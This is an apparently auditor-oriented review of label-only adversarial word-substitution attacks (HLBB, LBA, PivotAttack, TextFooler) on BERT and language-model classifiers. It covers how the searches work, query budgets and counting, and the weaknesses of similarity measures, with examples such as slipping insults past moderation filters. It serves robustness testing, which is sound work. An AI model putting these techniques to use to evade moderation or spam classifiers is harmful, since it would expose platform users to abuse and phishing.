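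Two of the printed formulas seem to work against their stated purpose. P increases with the candidate's perplexity, so the quality score rewards less fluent text. The g terms slightly penalise a candidate for being more similar to the original, although the paper includes them to guide the search towards texts that keep the original meaning. A tester who implements LBA from the paper would need to resolve both points.

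*LBA* also refers to the convergence guarantees of Metropolis–Hastings, but the standard guarantee assumes a fixed target and the true probabilities of proposing each move. LBA's target changes with every flip, and it picks positions and synonyms at random instead of using g. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. In *LBA*'s tests on BERT, the method changed fewer words than the other label-only attacks at every query budget.

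An ablation on short film reviews supports the use of flip counts. Adding them to quality raised the share of accepted texts that flipped the label from 21.8% to 28.8% and lowered the share of changed words from 16.6% to 14.0%. The paper says this test used 100 queries per review, but its figures for the full attack match those it reports elsewhere for 50 queries.

### Comparison with genetic search

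The attacks differ in whether they can revise an early choice and in how many texts they maintain.

| Attack | What it obtains from the labels | Starting text | Texts kept | Can it revise early choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | Which candidates keep the flip | Altered | 30 | Partly, by mixing candidates |
| TextHoaxer | When a rebuilt text flips | Altered | 1 | Yes, it rebuilds the text each time |
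| LeapAttack | A direction that preserves the flip | Altered | 1 | It can change synonyms again, but not restored words |
| HQA-Attack | Which replacements keep the flip | Altered | 1 | Partly, by returning to an earlier text |
| TextHacker | Weights for words and positions | Altered | Several | Partly, by mixing candidates |
| LimeAttack | A ranking of words | Original | 10 | No, but alternatives stay in the beam |
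| LBA | Flip counts for positions | Altered | 1 | Yes, at positions changed in the starting text |

HLBB's genetic search is less rigid than *LBA*'s criticism of greedy methods might suggest. If one candidate has restored "dull" and another still contains "muted", crossover can bring "muted" back. Once every candidate has the original word, the replacement cannot return, because mutation skips unchanged positions. A poor synonym can also survive for a long time by passing from parents to children, as Ye and colleagues point out in arguing for LeapAttack. LBA can change a restored word again, but it cannot change a word that the starting text left unchanged, even if replacing it would allow two others to be restored.

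Searching with a population also takes many queries. In each round, HLBB creates 29 children, submits each to check its label, and may use up to 51 more submissions to mutate it. One round can therefore take up to about 1,500 submissions, although the attack returns only one text. *TextLeak* (胡 and 占, 2024) reports that a label-only attack that first finds a promising region and then searches within it needed about 368 queries on average. This was roughly 5% of what a population-based attack used for a similar success rate, which implies that the population-based attack used about 7,000.

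Keeping a single text does not always take fewer queries. If ten words are still changed and LeapAttack tries five synonyms for each, one estimate takes 50 queries, in addition to those for restoring words. In *PivotAttack*'s tests on BERT with 100 queries per text, HLBB had a higher success rate than both TextHoaxer and LeapAttack on three of five datasets. With so few queries, HLBB's population may make little difference on long texts. Its random start can replace 45 words in a 150-word text, and testing each of them for restoration takes another 45 queries, so the attack may reach its limit before the genetic stage makes much progress.

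### The case against heavily altered starting texts

*PivotAttack*, first posted in March 2026 and published that July, criticises the random start. It calls the approach "outside-in" and argues that working back from such a distant text wastes queries and lowers the quality of the result. Zhu and colleagues made much the same objection in 2024 and added that a poor random start limits both the success rate and the quality of the final text.

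PivotAttack works "inside-out", from the original text. It looks for a pivot set, a small group of words that is enough to keep the original label when the attack masks other words at random. For a set S, the attack estimates

p_S = the probability that F(z) = F(x)

where z is a randomly masked version of x that leaves the words in S intact. The paper's example is the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline". Keeping "great" preserves the label more often than keeping any other single word, but not often enough to meet the threshold. Adding "character" does, and the two words become the pivot set.

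Finding the set takes many queries, so the attack treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, which means repeatedly deciding which of several uncertain options to test next. Here the options are the candidate sets, and each test submits one masked text. The attack calculates a confidence interval for every set and uses its next queries where the ranking is still uncertain. It adds one word at a time until a set meets the threshold or this stage has used its share of the queries.

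Before building a set, PivotAttack masks words throughout the text and stops if the label almost never changes. It decides using a lower confidence bound on the probability that the label stays the same. If all N masked texts keep the label, the bound is δ^(1/N), where δ is the accepted risk of error. With δ = 0.05, ten unchanged labels give a bound of 0.74 and 20 give 0.86. Stopping early saves queries for more promising texts, but some of the attack's failures are therefore texts on which it never tried a synonym.

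For the remaining texts, the attack replaces the pivot words with synonyms, choosing the version most similar to the original and skipping versions that change too many words. It moves on to other words if it has queries left.

PivotAttack has an advantage over LimeAttack's ranking because it considers words in combination. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", neither "hard" nor "resist" is positive alone, but together they express praise, and PivotAttack selects both. However, its reasoning has a gap, because a set of words that is enough to keep a label may not be necessary for it. If a review calls the plot "dull" and the acting "clumsy", either word might be enough for a negative label, so replacing only one might not change the label.

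An ablation suggests that the pivot words help only moderately, because the attack kept most of its success when a random set replaced the pivot set. Its success rate against a recurrent network fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on business reviews and from 50.6% to 46% on short film reviews.

With 100 queries per text, PivotAttack succeeded on 47.5% of the short film reviews against BERT, compared with 40.1% for LimeAttack and 36.6% for HLBB. HyGloadAttack, a 2024 attack that uses an altered starting text, did better on Amazon reviews, succeeding on 16.3% compared with 15.5% for PivotAttack. Against Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, PivotAttack succeeded on 32.1% of the film reviews and LimeAttack on 30.0%.

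The effect of the starting text depends on how many changed words a tester will accept. For HLBB against BERT on short film reviews, again with 100 queries, *LBA* reports a success rate of 93.6% with 27.2% of the words changed, while *PivotAttack* reports 36.6% with 5.3% changed. A stricter limit on changed words probably accounts for most of the difference. The random start finds a label flip quickly, but with so few queries the attack often cannot restore enough of the original words to meet a strict limit. *LBA* defends the random start as the practical choice when queries are scarce, and its own attack reduces the changes much faster than HLBB does. Neither 2026 paper compares its attack with the other's.

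## Query budgets

*Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* calls query efficiency the central design objective of label-only text attacks. But the same stated budget may allow two attacks different numbers of submissions, because counting methods differ across papers.

### What counts as a query

In the TextHoaxer paper, Ye and colleagues describe the attack as improving a starting text that already flips the label, but do not state whether the queries used to find that text count towards the budget. *LBA* counts them. Yu and colleagues' pseudocode for TextHacker counts the queries used in the random start and the local search. It has no line for checking the labels of texts made by mixing two parents, though their program may count those checks.

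A tester can avoid such doubts by counting queries at the connection to the classifier, because every query passes through it, whichever part of the attack sent it.

| Submission | Why it belongs in the count |
|---|---|
| First check of the original | The attack only applies to texts that the classifier labels correctly |
| Random start and restoration | On a long text these can use up a small budget |
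| Failed candidates | The attack learns from them, and the service charges for them |
| Repeats of the same text | They cost as much as new texts unless the tester has stored the label |
| Refusals and errors | A language model may decline to answer, but the call still took place |
| Confirmation runs | A label may change without any change in the text |

Refusals also affect the success rate. *PivotAttack* leaves out texts that language models refused to classify, so its success rates for those models cover only the texts that received a label.

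Confirmation runs matter most for classifiers built on language models. *LBA* set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0.1 for two of its models. At that setting, the same text can occasionally get different labels, and submitting hundreds of variants makes it more likely that one of these random changes will be counted as a flip. Submitting both the original and the altered text several more times shows whether the difference persists.

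The budget per text is the maximum for one original text. The total for a test also depends on how many texts the tester attacks and confirms:

total ≤ N + mB + 2cF

N is the number of sampled texts, m is the number the classifier labels correctly, B is the budget per text after the first check, F is the number of flips, and c is the number of times the tester resubmits each original and each altered text. In the invented moderation test of 100 comments, m = 90 and F = 72, so with B = 1,000 and c = 5 the tester makes N + mB + 2cF = 100 + 90,000 + 720 = 90,820 submissions.

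How a tester combines repeated runs affects the query budget per text. *PivotAttack* averages its results over three runs, which triples the total number of queries but leaves the budget per text unchanged. If a tester instead counts a text as a success when any of three runs changes its predicted label, the attack has had three times the budget for that text.

### A ceiling for HLBB

Maheshwary and colleagues published no query counts, but HLBB's settings imply an upper limit. In a 20-word text, the random start may replace 30% of the words, which is six. Suppose all six are still changed when the genetic stage begins:

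- Mutation: 6 positions × 25 mutations × 51 submissions = 7,650
- Crossover: 29 children × 100 rounds = 2,900
- Total: 10,550

The earlier stages add few submissions, 13 in this case: one for the first check, six for replacements and six for failed attempts to restore a word.

The total is a calculated upper bound. It assumes that every word has 50 usable synonyms, no mutation restores the original word, every position reaches its limit of 25 mutations, and the search runs for all 100 rounds. Few searches would meet all these conditions. Many words lose synonyms when the attack removes those with a different part of speech, and each restored word ends the mutations at its position in that candidate.

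The ceiling also depends on what the limit of 25 applies to. The calculation applies it to each position over the whole search, which allows 150 mutations. Creating the first population uses six, and each round can use 29 more, so the search could reach the limit in its fifth round and only recombine existing words in the other 95 rounds. If the limit applied to each candidate separately and never took effect, the ceiling would be about 151,000.

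Storing labels would save many of the crossover queries. If two parents differ at two positions, crossover can produce only four different texts, two of which are the parents. HLBB creates 29 children from the pair, but a tester who stores labels needs at most two new ones. This works only if the classifier always gives the same text the same label.

### Results at different budgets

*LBA* allows far fewer queries. It uses samples of 500 texts from each of four datasets and sets three budgets for each dataset, based on the average number of queries TextFooler needed. That average was 110 for short film reviews (MR) and 733 for long ones (IMDB).

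The table gives the results against BERT. "Success" is the attack success rate and "changed" the average perturbation rate of the successful texts.

| Dataset | Budget | Success, label-only attacks | Changed, HLBB | Changed, LBA | Success, TextFooler | Changed, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 90.7% | 31.0% | 14.0% | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| MR | 100 | 93.6% | 27.2% | 12.4% | 51.9% | 13.9% |
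| MR | 150 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 12.1% | 73.2% | 14.9% |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 14.3% | 16.1% | 6.3% |
| AG News | 200 | 86.0% | 35.1% | 13.7% | 36.2% | 10.2% |
| AG News | 300 | 87.7% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 55.9% | 14.4% |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1% | 34.2% | 8.2% | 32.2% | 7.7% |
| Yelp | 400 | 99.4% | 25.3% | 7.3% | 63.0% | 8.0% |
| Yelp | 600 | 99.6% | 20.2% | 6.6% | 80.1% | 8.3% |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3% | 22.9% | 4.2% | 40.3% | 3.1% |
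| IMDB | 700 | 88.8% | 19.9% | 3.9% | 66.0% | 4.5% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 93.3% | 18.8% | 3.7% | 75.0% | 5.4% |

All the label-only attacks have the same success rate because they use the same random start. On short reviews, tripling the query budget raises that rate by only four percentage points. More queries mainly bring the final text closer to the original.

Within this range, the choice of search method matters more than the budget. On every dataset, LBA changes fewer words with the smallest budget than HLBB does with the largest. Other attacks can nearly match LBA when the classifier is easier to fool and the budget is large. Against a recurrent network on IMDB, HQA-Attack changed 10.2% of the words with 400 queries and 2.2% with 1,000, while LBA changed 2.0% and 1.9%.

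The high success rates depend on a loose limit on how many words an attack may change. HLBB changed an average of 31.0% of words on MR and 39.3% on AG News. Both figures exceed the 30% that its random start may replace, so the version in these tests cannot have enforced that cap. Many of these successes would not count under Maheshwary and colleagues' 25% limit for final texts. A success rate of 90.7% after 50 queries therefore mainly shows that BERT's label tends to change when an attack replaces enough words with synonyms.

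Some of the differences amount to only a few texts. *LBA* reports only percentages, but those for BERT on MR are all consistent with 482 attacked reviews, so the rise from 93.6% to 94.6% is five reviews. On IMDB the percentages are consistent with 268 attacked reviews, but a classifier with about 90% accuracy should leave around 450 to attack from a sample of 500, and the paper does not explain the gap. If an auditor prints the counts next to the percentages, readers don't have to infer them.

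The language models in the paper were harder to fool than BERT on long texts. With 200 queries per Yelp review, the random start succeeded on 97.1% of the texts against BERT, but on only 63.1% against LLaMA 2, 74.7% against Vicuna and 50.7% against a model that the paper calls GPT-4o. LBA also had to change 22.3% of the words to fool "GPT-4o", compared with 8.2% for BERT. The paper's version name for this model includes "mini-tts", which suggests a smaller text-to-speech model, so it is unclear which model these figures describe. All three language models are old by now, so their success rates don't show how easily a current service could be fooled.

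### Comparing label-only access with score access

With 50 queries per short review, TextFooler succeeds on 13.7% of the texts, while the label-only attacks succeed on 90.7%. Judging by success rates alone, TextFooler seems to do worse despite having access to the classifier's scores.

The gap comes from how the attacks begin. TextFooler ranks the words before replacing any, which takes about 20 submissions for a 20-word review and leaves about 30 for trying synonyms. The random start replaces another word with every submission and accepts any result that flips the label. A tester with score access can run this or any other label-only attack by ignoring the scores, so score access cannot make a tester worse off. The table therefore compares search designs more than levels of access.

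The perturbation rates mislead in the other direction. With 50 queries, TextFooler changes 11.4% of the words and LBA 14.0%, but TextFooler's average covers about 66 reviews and LBA's about 437. The 66 are probably the easiest to flip, and as a larger budget lets TextFooler succeed on harder reviews, its average rises to 14.9%. It then changes more words than LBA, HQA-Attack and LeapAttack, although with 50 queries it changes fewer than any label-only attack. *LBA* excludes from its comparison of text quality any attack whose success rate is more than 20 points below the others'. A tester could also compare two attacks only on texts that both flipped, or count how many of all the attacked texts each one flipped within the same limit on changed words.

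The gap in success also depends on the classifier. Against a convolutional network on MR, TextFooler reached a 96.1% success rate with 150 queries, compared with 98.1% for the label-only attacks.

Text length can change which attack succeeds more often. With 2,000 queries per text, Yu and colleagues also tested a score-based attack that uses particle swarm optimisation, another population-based search. Against BERT, it succeeded on 74.4% of the short film reviews, compared with 65.8% for HLBB. For the longer IMDB reviews, its success rate was 60.3%, compared with 77.0% for HLBB. The query budget was about 100 per word for a short review, but only about nine per word for an average IMDB review.

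An attack's name does not always indicate what access it had to the classifier. Ye and colleagues also list results for TextFooler, but they gave it labels instead of scores and the same random start as the other attacks, so those results cannot show how TextFooler performs with scores.

### From a budget to a plan

A test of 500 texts with 1,000 queries each can take 500,000 calls. That takes about 5.8 days of continuous testing at one call per second, or about 14 hours at ten per second. Running one attack on one classifier with the largest *LBA* budget for each of the four datasets would take up to 1,025,000 calls, or 12 days at one per second. If HLBB reached its ceiling on 500 short texts, it would need about 5.3 million calls, or 61 days at the same rate.

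The service's response time sets another limit. Each LBA query depends on the label returned for the previous one, so if the service takes half a second to reply, 1,000 queries take more than eight minutes. HLBB can submit all the synonyms for one position together. With either attack, a tester can work on several texts at once until the calls reach the service's rate limit. Zhu and colleagues point out that most real services, including those of Hugging Face and OpenAI, limit the number of calls.

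Costs scale in the same way. At an invented price of $1 per 1,000 calls, 500,000 calls cost $500. Providers of language models usually charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and the tester pays for the instructions as well as the text. *PivotAttack*'s prompt for sorting questions into ten topics includes the list of topics and several worked examples, which the tester must resend with every candidate. At 300 tokens per call, the same 500,000 calls use 150 million tokens, which cost $75 at an invented price of $0.50 per million. Prices and rate limits change, so the plan should record the provider's terms on the day the tester calculated the cost.

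If the total number of queries is fixed, the tester has to choose between more texts and more queries per text. A budget of 100,000 queries covers 1,000 texts with 100 queries each, or 100 texts with 1,000 each. For an attack success rate near 50%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 texts and 10 points with 100. Testing more texts is better for estimating how often the classifier fails under a limited attack, while searching longer on fewer texts is better for finding out whether a determined attacker could eventually succeed.

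Long texts also need more queries than short ones. *PivotAttack* uses a flat limit of 100 queries in its main comparison, or about five or six per word for an MR review but fewer than one per word for a Yelp review. Its success rate against BERT was 47.5% on MR and 9.7% on Yelp. The datasets differ in more than length, but with so few queries per word, the low Yelp figure is weak evidence that BERT is more robust on business reviews. *LBA*'s budgets increase with text length, though not in proportion. Its smallest budget allows 2.5 queries per word on MR and 1.3 on Yelp.

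### Fixing the budget in advance

An auditor who chooses the query budget after seeing the results can pick one that supports the conclusion they want, without misreporting any numbers. TextFooler fooled BERT on 13.7% of the short reviews with 50 queries and on 73.2% with 150, so an auditor could make the classifier look robust by stopping at 50 and calling that a reasonable limit, or fragile by continuing to 150.

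The tester should write down the query budget, the number of runs and the limits on acceptable texts before the first submission. The budget should reflect how many attempts the attacker in question could plausibly make. A person trying to get one comment past a moderation service may try a few dozen versions by hand, while a spammer with a program and many accounts could try thousands. If the budget turns out to be too small, the tester can extend it, but should also report the result for the original budget and label the later result as an extension.

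Even a well-chosen budget gives only one point, and a curve gives more information. For each text i, let T_i be the number of the query that first produced an acceptable flip. The success rate after q queries is

R(q) = (number of texts with T_i ≤ q) / m

where m is again the number of texts the classifier labelled correctly at first. Texts without an acceptable flip stay in the denominator. *BufferSearch* (2023), which presents an attack designed to use fewer queries, compares attacks both without a query limit and by the number of adversarial examples they find as the limit rises.

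The average number of queries per success is a poor measure of an attack's efficiency because it leaves out the failures. An attack that succeeds on 10 of 100 texts after an average of 20 queries looks more efficient than one that succeeds on 90 after an average of 80. But the second attack may have flipped the same 10 texts just as quickly, and its average may be higher only because it also flipped harder ones.

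For attacks with a random start, the curve also depends on how many changed words the tester accepts. The invented results below show the query at which an attack first found a flip for each of five reviews, under three limits on changed words.

| Review | Any number of words | At most 25% of words | At most 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 18 | 140 |
| B | 9 | 60 | none |
| C | 4 | 4 | 35 |
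| D | 22 | 95 | 480 |
| E | none | none | none |
| **Success after 50 queries** | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| **Success after 500 queries** | 80% | 80% | 60% |

Without a limit on changed words, the curve is flat from the 22nd query onwards, and 50 queries seem to be plenty. When the attack can change at most 10% of the words, it still produces new successes at query 480.

Published results for HLBB vary just as widely. All of the following come from attacks on BERT with short film reviews.

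| Source | Budget | Success | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PivotAttack* | 100 | 36.6% | 5.3% |
| *LBA* | 100 | 93.6% | 27.2% |
| Ye and colleagues | 1,000 | accuracy falls to 1.0% | 14.5% |
| Yu and colleagues | 2,000 | 65.8% | 11.4% |

The 2,000-query attack has a lower success rate than the 100-query attack in *LBA*. The papers differ in their samples, their fine-tuned models and which texts they accept, so these figures do not show how success rate changes with query budget. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) similarly objected in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* that the attacks in earlier comparisons did not all search the same set of possible texts. An attack with longer synonym lists or looser limits has more ways to succeed, which can make it look more query-efficient.

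A tester who logs every submission with its number, text and label can draw all the curves from a single run, including curves for limits proposed later. This works for HLBB and LBA because they search the same way whatever the budget and stop when it runs out.

PivotAttack plans around its budget. It may spend up to 80% of the queries on finding pivot words, which is 80 queries out of 100 but 240 out of 300. Its limit on changed words also depends on how many queries remain:

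h = min(h_max, h_base + B_rm / L)

Here h is the largest share of words PivotAttack may change, h_base and h_max are the lower and upper settings for that share, B_rm is the number of remaining queries, and L is the number of words in the text. Early in a run, the attack can therefore accept a text that it would skip near the end. The first 100 queries of a 300-query run do not show what PivotAttack would have done with a budget of 100, so each point on its curve needs a separate run. Covering the paper's six budgets, from 50 to 500, would take up to 1,300 queries per text instead of 500.

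## Measuring semantic similarity

A limit on changed words is easy to enforce, but the tester wants to know whether the altered text still means the same as the original. Attacks estimate this automatically and use the estimates to limit which replacements they may try, to guide the search, and to judge the final text. HLBB limits replacements with synonym lists and a part-of-speech filter, and guides its search with scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). Maheshwary and colleagues also report average USE scores among their results.

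The attack in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) stops altering a text once its similarity to the original falls below a threshold. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), one language model rates each altered sentence's similarity to the original from 1 to 10, and another uses the rating to help write the next version.

A similarity measure can be good enough for one purpose but not another. A filter on replacements is useful even if it only removes obvious mistakes, and a measure that guides a search mainly needs to be fast to compute. Judging the final text is harder, because the measure must be accurate for the particular text the attack selected.

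### Measures of single words

Ordinary word vectors put words close together if they occur in similar contexts, so "cheap" ends up near "expensive". HLBB's synonym lists come from vectors adjusted by counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms farther apart.

Few of the neighbours are strict synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of each word that TextFooler had replaced in a set of news texts and checked them against WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms by word sense. On average, only 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense the sentence required. Another 1.01 were synonyms in a different sense, as "urge" is for "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", and 1.55 were other forms of the same word. The remaining 27 or so were none of these. WordNet is a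 strict standard and nobody rated the remaining words by hand, so some may be acceptable. But one of HLBB's published examples replaces "computer" with "machinery" in a question about antivirus software.

The lists contained no antonyms recorded in WordNet, but some substitutions still reverse the meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) includes a review that TextFooler changed from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and another in which "impossible" became "conceivable".

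Attacks often require a minimum cosine similarity between the old and new words. Chiang and Lee tested how well such a threshold separates synonyms that match the word's sense in context from other replacements. On their scale, a perfect filter scores 1 and a random one 0.5. The threshold scored 0.98 against antonyms but only 0.63 against synonyms of a different sense of the word. Against other forms of the same word it scored 0.43, which is worse than chance. Raising the threshold therefore favours swaps such as "recommends" for "recommend", which are usually ungrammatical.

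A part-of-speech filter removes nouns that would replace adjectives, but it doesn't check whether a replacement preserves meaning. TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", where every replacement has the same part of speech as the original word. The perturbation rate, which is the share of words changed, doesn't measure meaning either. Replacing "hardly" in an eight-word review gives a rate of 12.5%, the same as replacing a word with a harmless synonym.

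### Measures of whole texts

A sentence encoder can in principle take context into account, since it computes one vector for the whole text. Cosine similarity between Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) vectors is still a standard measure, and *RL-ATTACK* (2026) reports it alongside the share of changed tokens as an indicator of preserved meaning.

Chiang and Lee tested USE by replacing one to ten words of a news text with words of a single kind, such as synonyms or antonyms. Texts with antonyms scored about as high as texts with synonyms. Even with random common words, the average score stayed above roughly 0.80, while attacks often set their threshold at about 0.85 or lower. The scores for valid and invalid replacements overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. This is probably because texts that share nearly all their words get similar vectors, and developers rarely train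 encoders to tell such texts apart.

Similarity scores from newer encoders correlate better with human ratings on ordinary sentence pairs. Morris and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.865 for a fine-tuned BERT encoder and 0.782 for USE. This does not show that the BERT encoder can detect one harmful word in an otherwise identical text. Chiang and Lee found that the other encoders they tried behaved much like USE, and they suggest DiffCSE, which other researchers have shown to be sensitive to small differences.

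BERTScore computes a vector for each word in its context, matches it to the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. Because of this averaging, a few changed words barely lower the score. If five words in a 100-word text match at only 0.7 and the other 95 match at 1, the score is 0.985. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, reports BERTScores above 0.98 for word-level attacks that modified about 7% to 14% of the text. The paper describes this as high semantic similarity, but one would also expect such scores if a few changes reversed a claim and most of the text stayed the same.

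Entailment models, which judge whether one sentence follows from another, compare meaning more directly. If each text entails the other, they make the same claims. Requiring entailment in both directions is too strict for some tests, since a rewording that omits an irrelevant detail fails. The models are also vulnerable to the kind of word replacement they would have to assess here, which HLBB used to fool them.

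A tester can also ask a language model whether two texts mean the same thing. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) asked ChatGPT and three English teachers two separate questions about altered news titles, one about fluency and one about preserved meaning. Separate questions matter because a single "quality" rating could be high for a well-written text whose meaning has changed. If the classifier under test is itself a language model, a judge model from the same family may make the same mistakes.

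### Fluency is a separate question

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | preceding words))

Here n is the number of words or word parts, and p is the probability the model gives to each one. A lower value means the text is more predictable. Grammar checkers such as LanguageTool instead count errors, mainly using hand-written rules.

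Neither tool compares the meanings of two texts. Morris and colleagues illustrate the difference between grammar and meaning with Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning but keeps the sentence grammatical, while replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the grammar but preserves the meaning.

Grammar checkers also miss many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news texts in which LanguageTool had found no errors and changed an average of 4.37 verbs per text to an incorrect form. LanguageTool then reported only 0.97 errors per text.

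How much fluency matters depends on the attacker's goal. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras) points out that a phishing email must get past a spam filter and still look plausible to its recipient. Someone trying to get an insult past a moderation filter has less need for fluency, because an ungrammatical insult still offends. An auditor who discards every ungrammatical text from a moderation test could therefore miss real failures.

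### Five hard pairs

The pairs below are invented illustrations without scores. A good measure of meaning should accept only the paraphrase.

| Change | Original | Altered text | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added negation | The drug is safe for children. | The drug is not safe for children. | No |
| Swapped name | Police questioned Keller about the fire. | Police questioned Brandt about the fire. | No |
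| Near-antonym | The repair was fairly cheap. | The repair was fairly costly. | No |
| Removed hedge | The mayor reportedly took bribes. | The mayor took bribes. | No |
| Faithful paraphrase | The firm sacked half its staff. | The company dismissed one in two employees. | Yes |

The perturbation rate reverses the correct order of the pairs, because the paraphrase changes almost every word and each of the other pairs differs by only one. Sentence encoders and BERTScore are likely to give the first four pairs high scores for the same reason. Chiang and Lee's experiment supports this for antonyms.

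A part-of-speech filter accepts both the new name and "costly". Counter-fitted vectors should block "costly", but a synonym list does not apply to an added "not" or a deleted "reportedly". HLBB only replaces words, so it cannot make either of those changes. However, replacing "hardly" has much the same effect as deleting a negation. An attack that rewrites whole sentences can make all five changes.

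An entailment model is more likely to detect the change in meaning in these pairs if the tester runs it in both directions. A report that the mayor took bribes does not establish that he took them, so the original does not entail the altered text. But a model might well accept the inference from the altered text to the original.

How much a change in meaning matters depends on the classifier's task. Swapping the owner's name in a restaurant review does not affect whether the review is positive, but swapping a name in a news claim could make the claim false. Even a perfect measure of meaning would not always show whether the correct label had changed. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

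### What a threshold depends on

The same similarity cut-off can appear as 0.5, 0.84 or 0.88, depending on the formula. TextFooler's program calculates similarity as 1 − θ, where θ is the angle in radians between two USE vectors, and requires a similarity of at least 0.5. According to a comment in TextAttack's source code, TextFooler's formula omits a division by π. With the division, the cut-off becomes 1 − 0.5/π, or 0.84. As a cosine similarity, it is cos(0.5), or 0.88.

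TextAttack's version of TextFooler also compares only a 15-word window around the replacement, and it skips the check for texts shorter than the window. In Chiang and Lee's tests, whole texts scored even higher than windows because they contain more unchanged words.

It also compares each new text with the previous version instead of the original, so small changes can add up. If each step can move the whole-text vector by up to 0.5 radians, three steps can move it by up to 1.5 radians, leaving a cosine similarity to the original of 0.07. This is a theoretical extreme, but it shows why a test record should state which two texts the tester compared.

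Text length also has a large effect on USE similarity. HLBB's altered texts averaged 0.89 on IMDB but only 0.45 on SNLI, which has short sentences. Human raters, who scored each text's similarity to its original as 0, 0.5 or 1, gave nearly equal averages for the two datasets, 0.93 and 0.90.

Altered texts with a high similarity score on one dataset can be worse than lower-scoring texts on another. In *LBA*'s tests with the smallest budgets, HLBB's texts had an average similarity of 0.82 on IMDB and 0.69 on Yelp. GPT-4o, the paper's judge, gave the altered texts their correct original label 61% of the time on IMDB and 93% on Yelp.

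A small change in the similarity threshold can also change the result. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) altered statements to mislead human judges of deception. Of the altered statements, 98% had a cosine similarity to the original above 0.80, but only 66% reached 0.90.

### What stricter thresholds did to success rates

Morris and colleagues set their thresholds using human ratings. For each attack and dataset, they first took 100 successful texts and asked crowd workers whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Ten people rated each text. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack averaged 2.70. Both averages were below 4 ("agree"), the minimum that Morris and colleagues proposed.

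They then asked people about pairs of words and set the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. With that limit, they generated texts at five sentence-level thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected new ratings. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the texts kept their meaning. The 0.98 threshold applies to a fine-tuned BERT encoder and cannot be transferred to USE.

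The adjusted attack, TFAdjusted, uses TextFooler's search with these two thresholds and LanguageTool. The table shows results against BERT, including those Morris and colleagues got after removing one of the thresholds.

| Dataset | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Without the word threshold | Without the sentence threshold | Meaning rating, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 3.41 → 4.06 |
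| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | not rated |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% | not rated |

The success rate fell by at least 71 percentage points on every dataset. The word threshold caused most of this drop. Without that threshold, the attack succeeded as often on IMDB as the original TextFooler, even though every text still needed a similarity score of at least 0.98 from the sentence encoder.

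More than 13.9% of the IMDB reviews may have a valid adversarial example, because a strict threshold also rejects texts that people would accept, and a better search might find valid texts that TextFooler's greedy method missed. Morris and colleagues tested the second possibility on MR by running the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues under the same strict limits. It succeeded on 12.0% of the reviews, compared with 10.6% for the greedy search, but took about 4,430 queries per text instead of 27. Both searches use the classifier's scores and replace single words, so the experiment doesn't show how often a label-only attack or a full paraphrase would succeed under equally strict limits.

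Chiang and Lee later found that many of TFAdjusted's replacements were other forms of the same word, often ungrammatical ones, which changes how to interpret the attacks that still succeeded. A high word-similarity threshold favours these forms, and LanguageTool misses many of the errors. In Morris and colleagues' opening example, changing "Skip the film" to "Skip the films" flips BERT's label from negative to positive. The meaning is almost unchanged, so this is a real weakness in BERT, but a narrower one than vulnerability to synonyms.

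Some newer attacks choose their similarity thresholds partly for their effect on attack success. *From Insight to Exploit* describes its threshold as a way to trade closeness to the original text against attack success, and sets it for the best balance between the two. This is reasonable when designing an attack but poorly suited to an audit, because the standard for an acceptable text would then depend partly on how many successes the tester wanted.

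### Reporting the score that the search maximised

HLBB picks the synonym with the highest USE score, which favours both texts that are close to the original and texts whose similarity the encoder overestimates. The selected text's score is therefore high partly because of encoder error.

Suppose 50 synonyms preserve the meaning equally well, and the encoder's score for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of 50 such errors averages about 2.25 standard deviations, so the top-scoring text's score is about 0.045 too high on average. HLBB repeats this selection over many positions and rounds, which gives it more opportunities to select texts whose scores are too high.

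The high score is therefore weak evidence that the text kept its meaning. The genetic stage raised the average similarity in the HLBB ablation, but because that stage searches for higher scores, the increase mainly shows that the search works. The drop in the number of changed words is somewhat better evidence, and the human ratings are better still. However, Maheshwary and colleagues did not collect ratings for texts from before the genetic stage.

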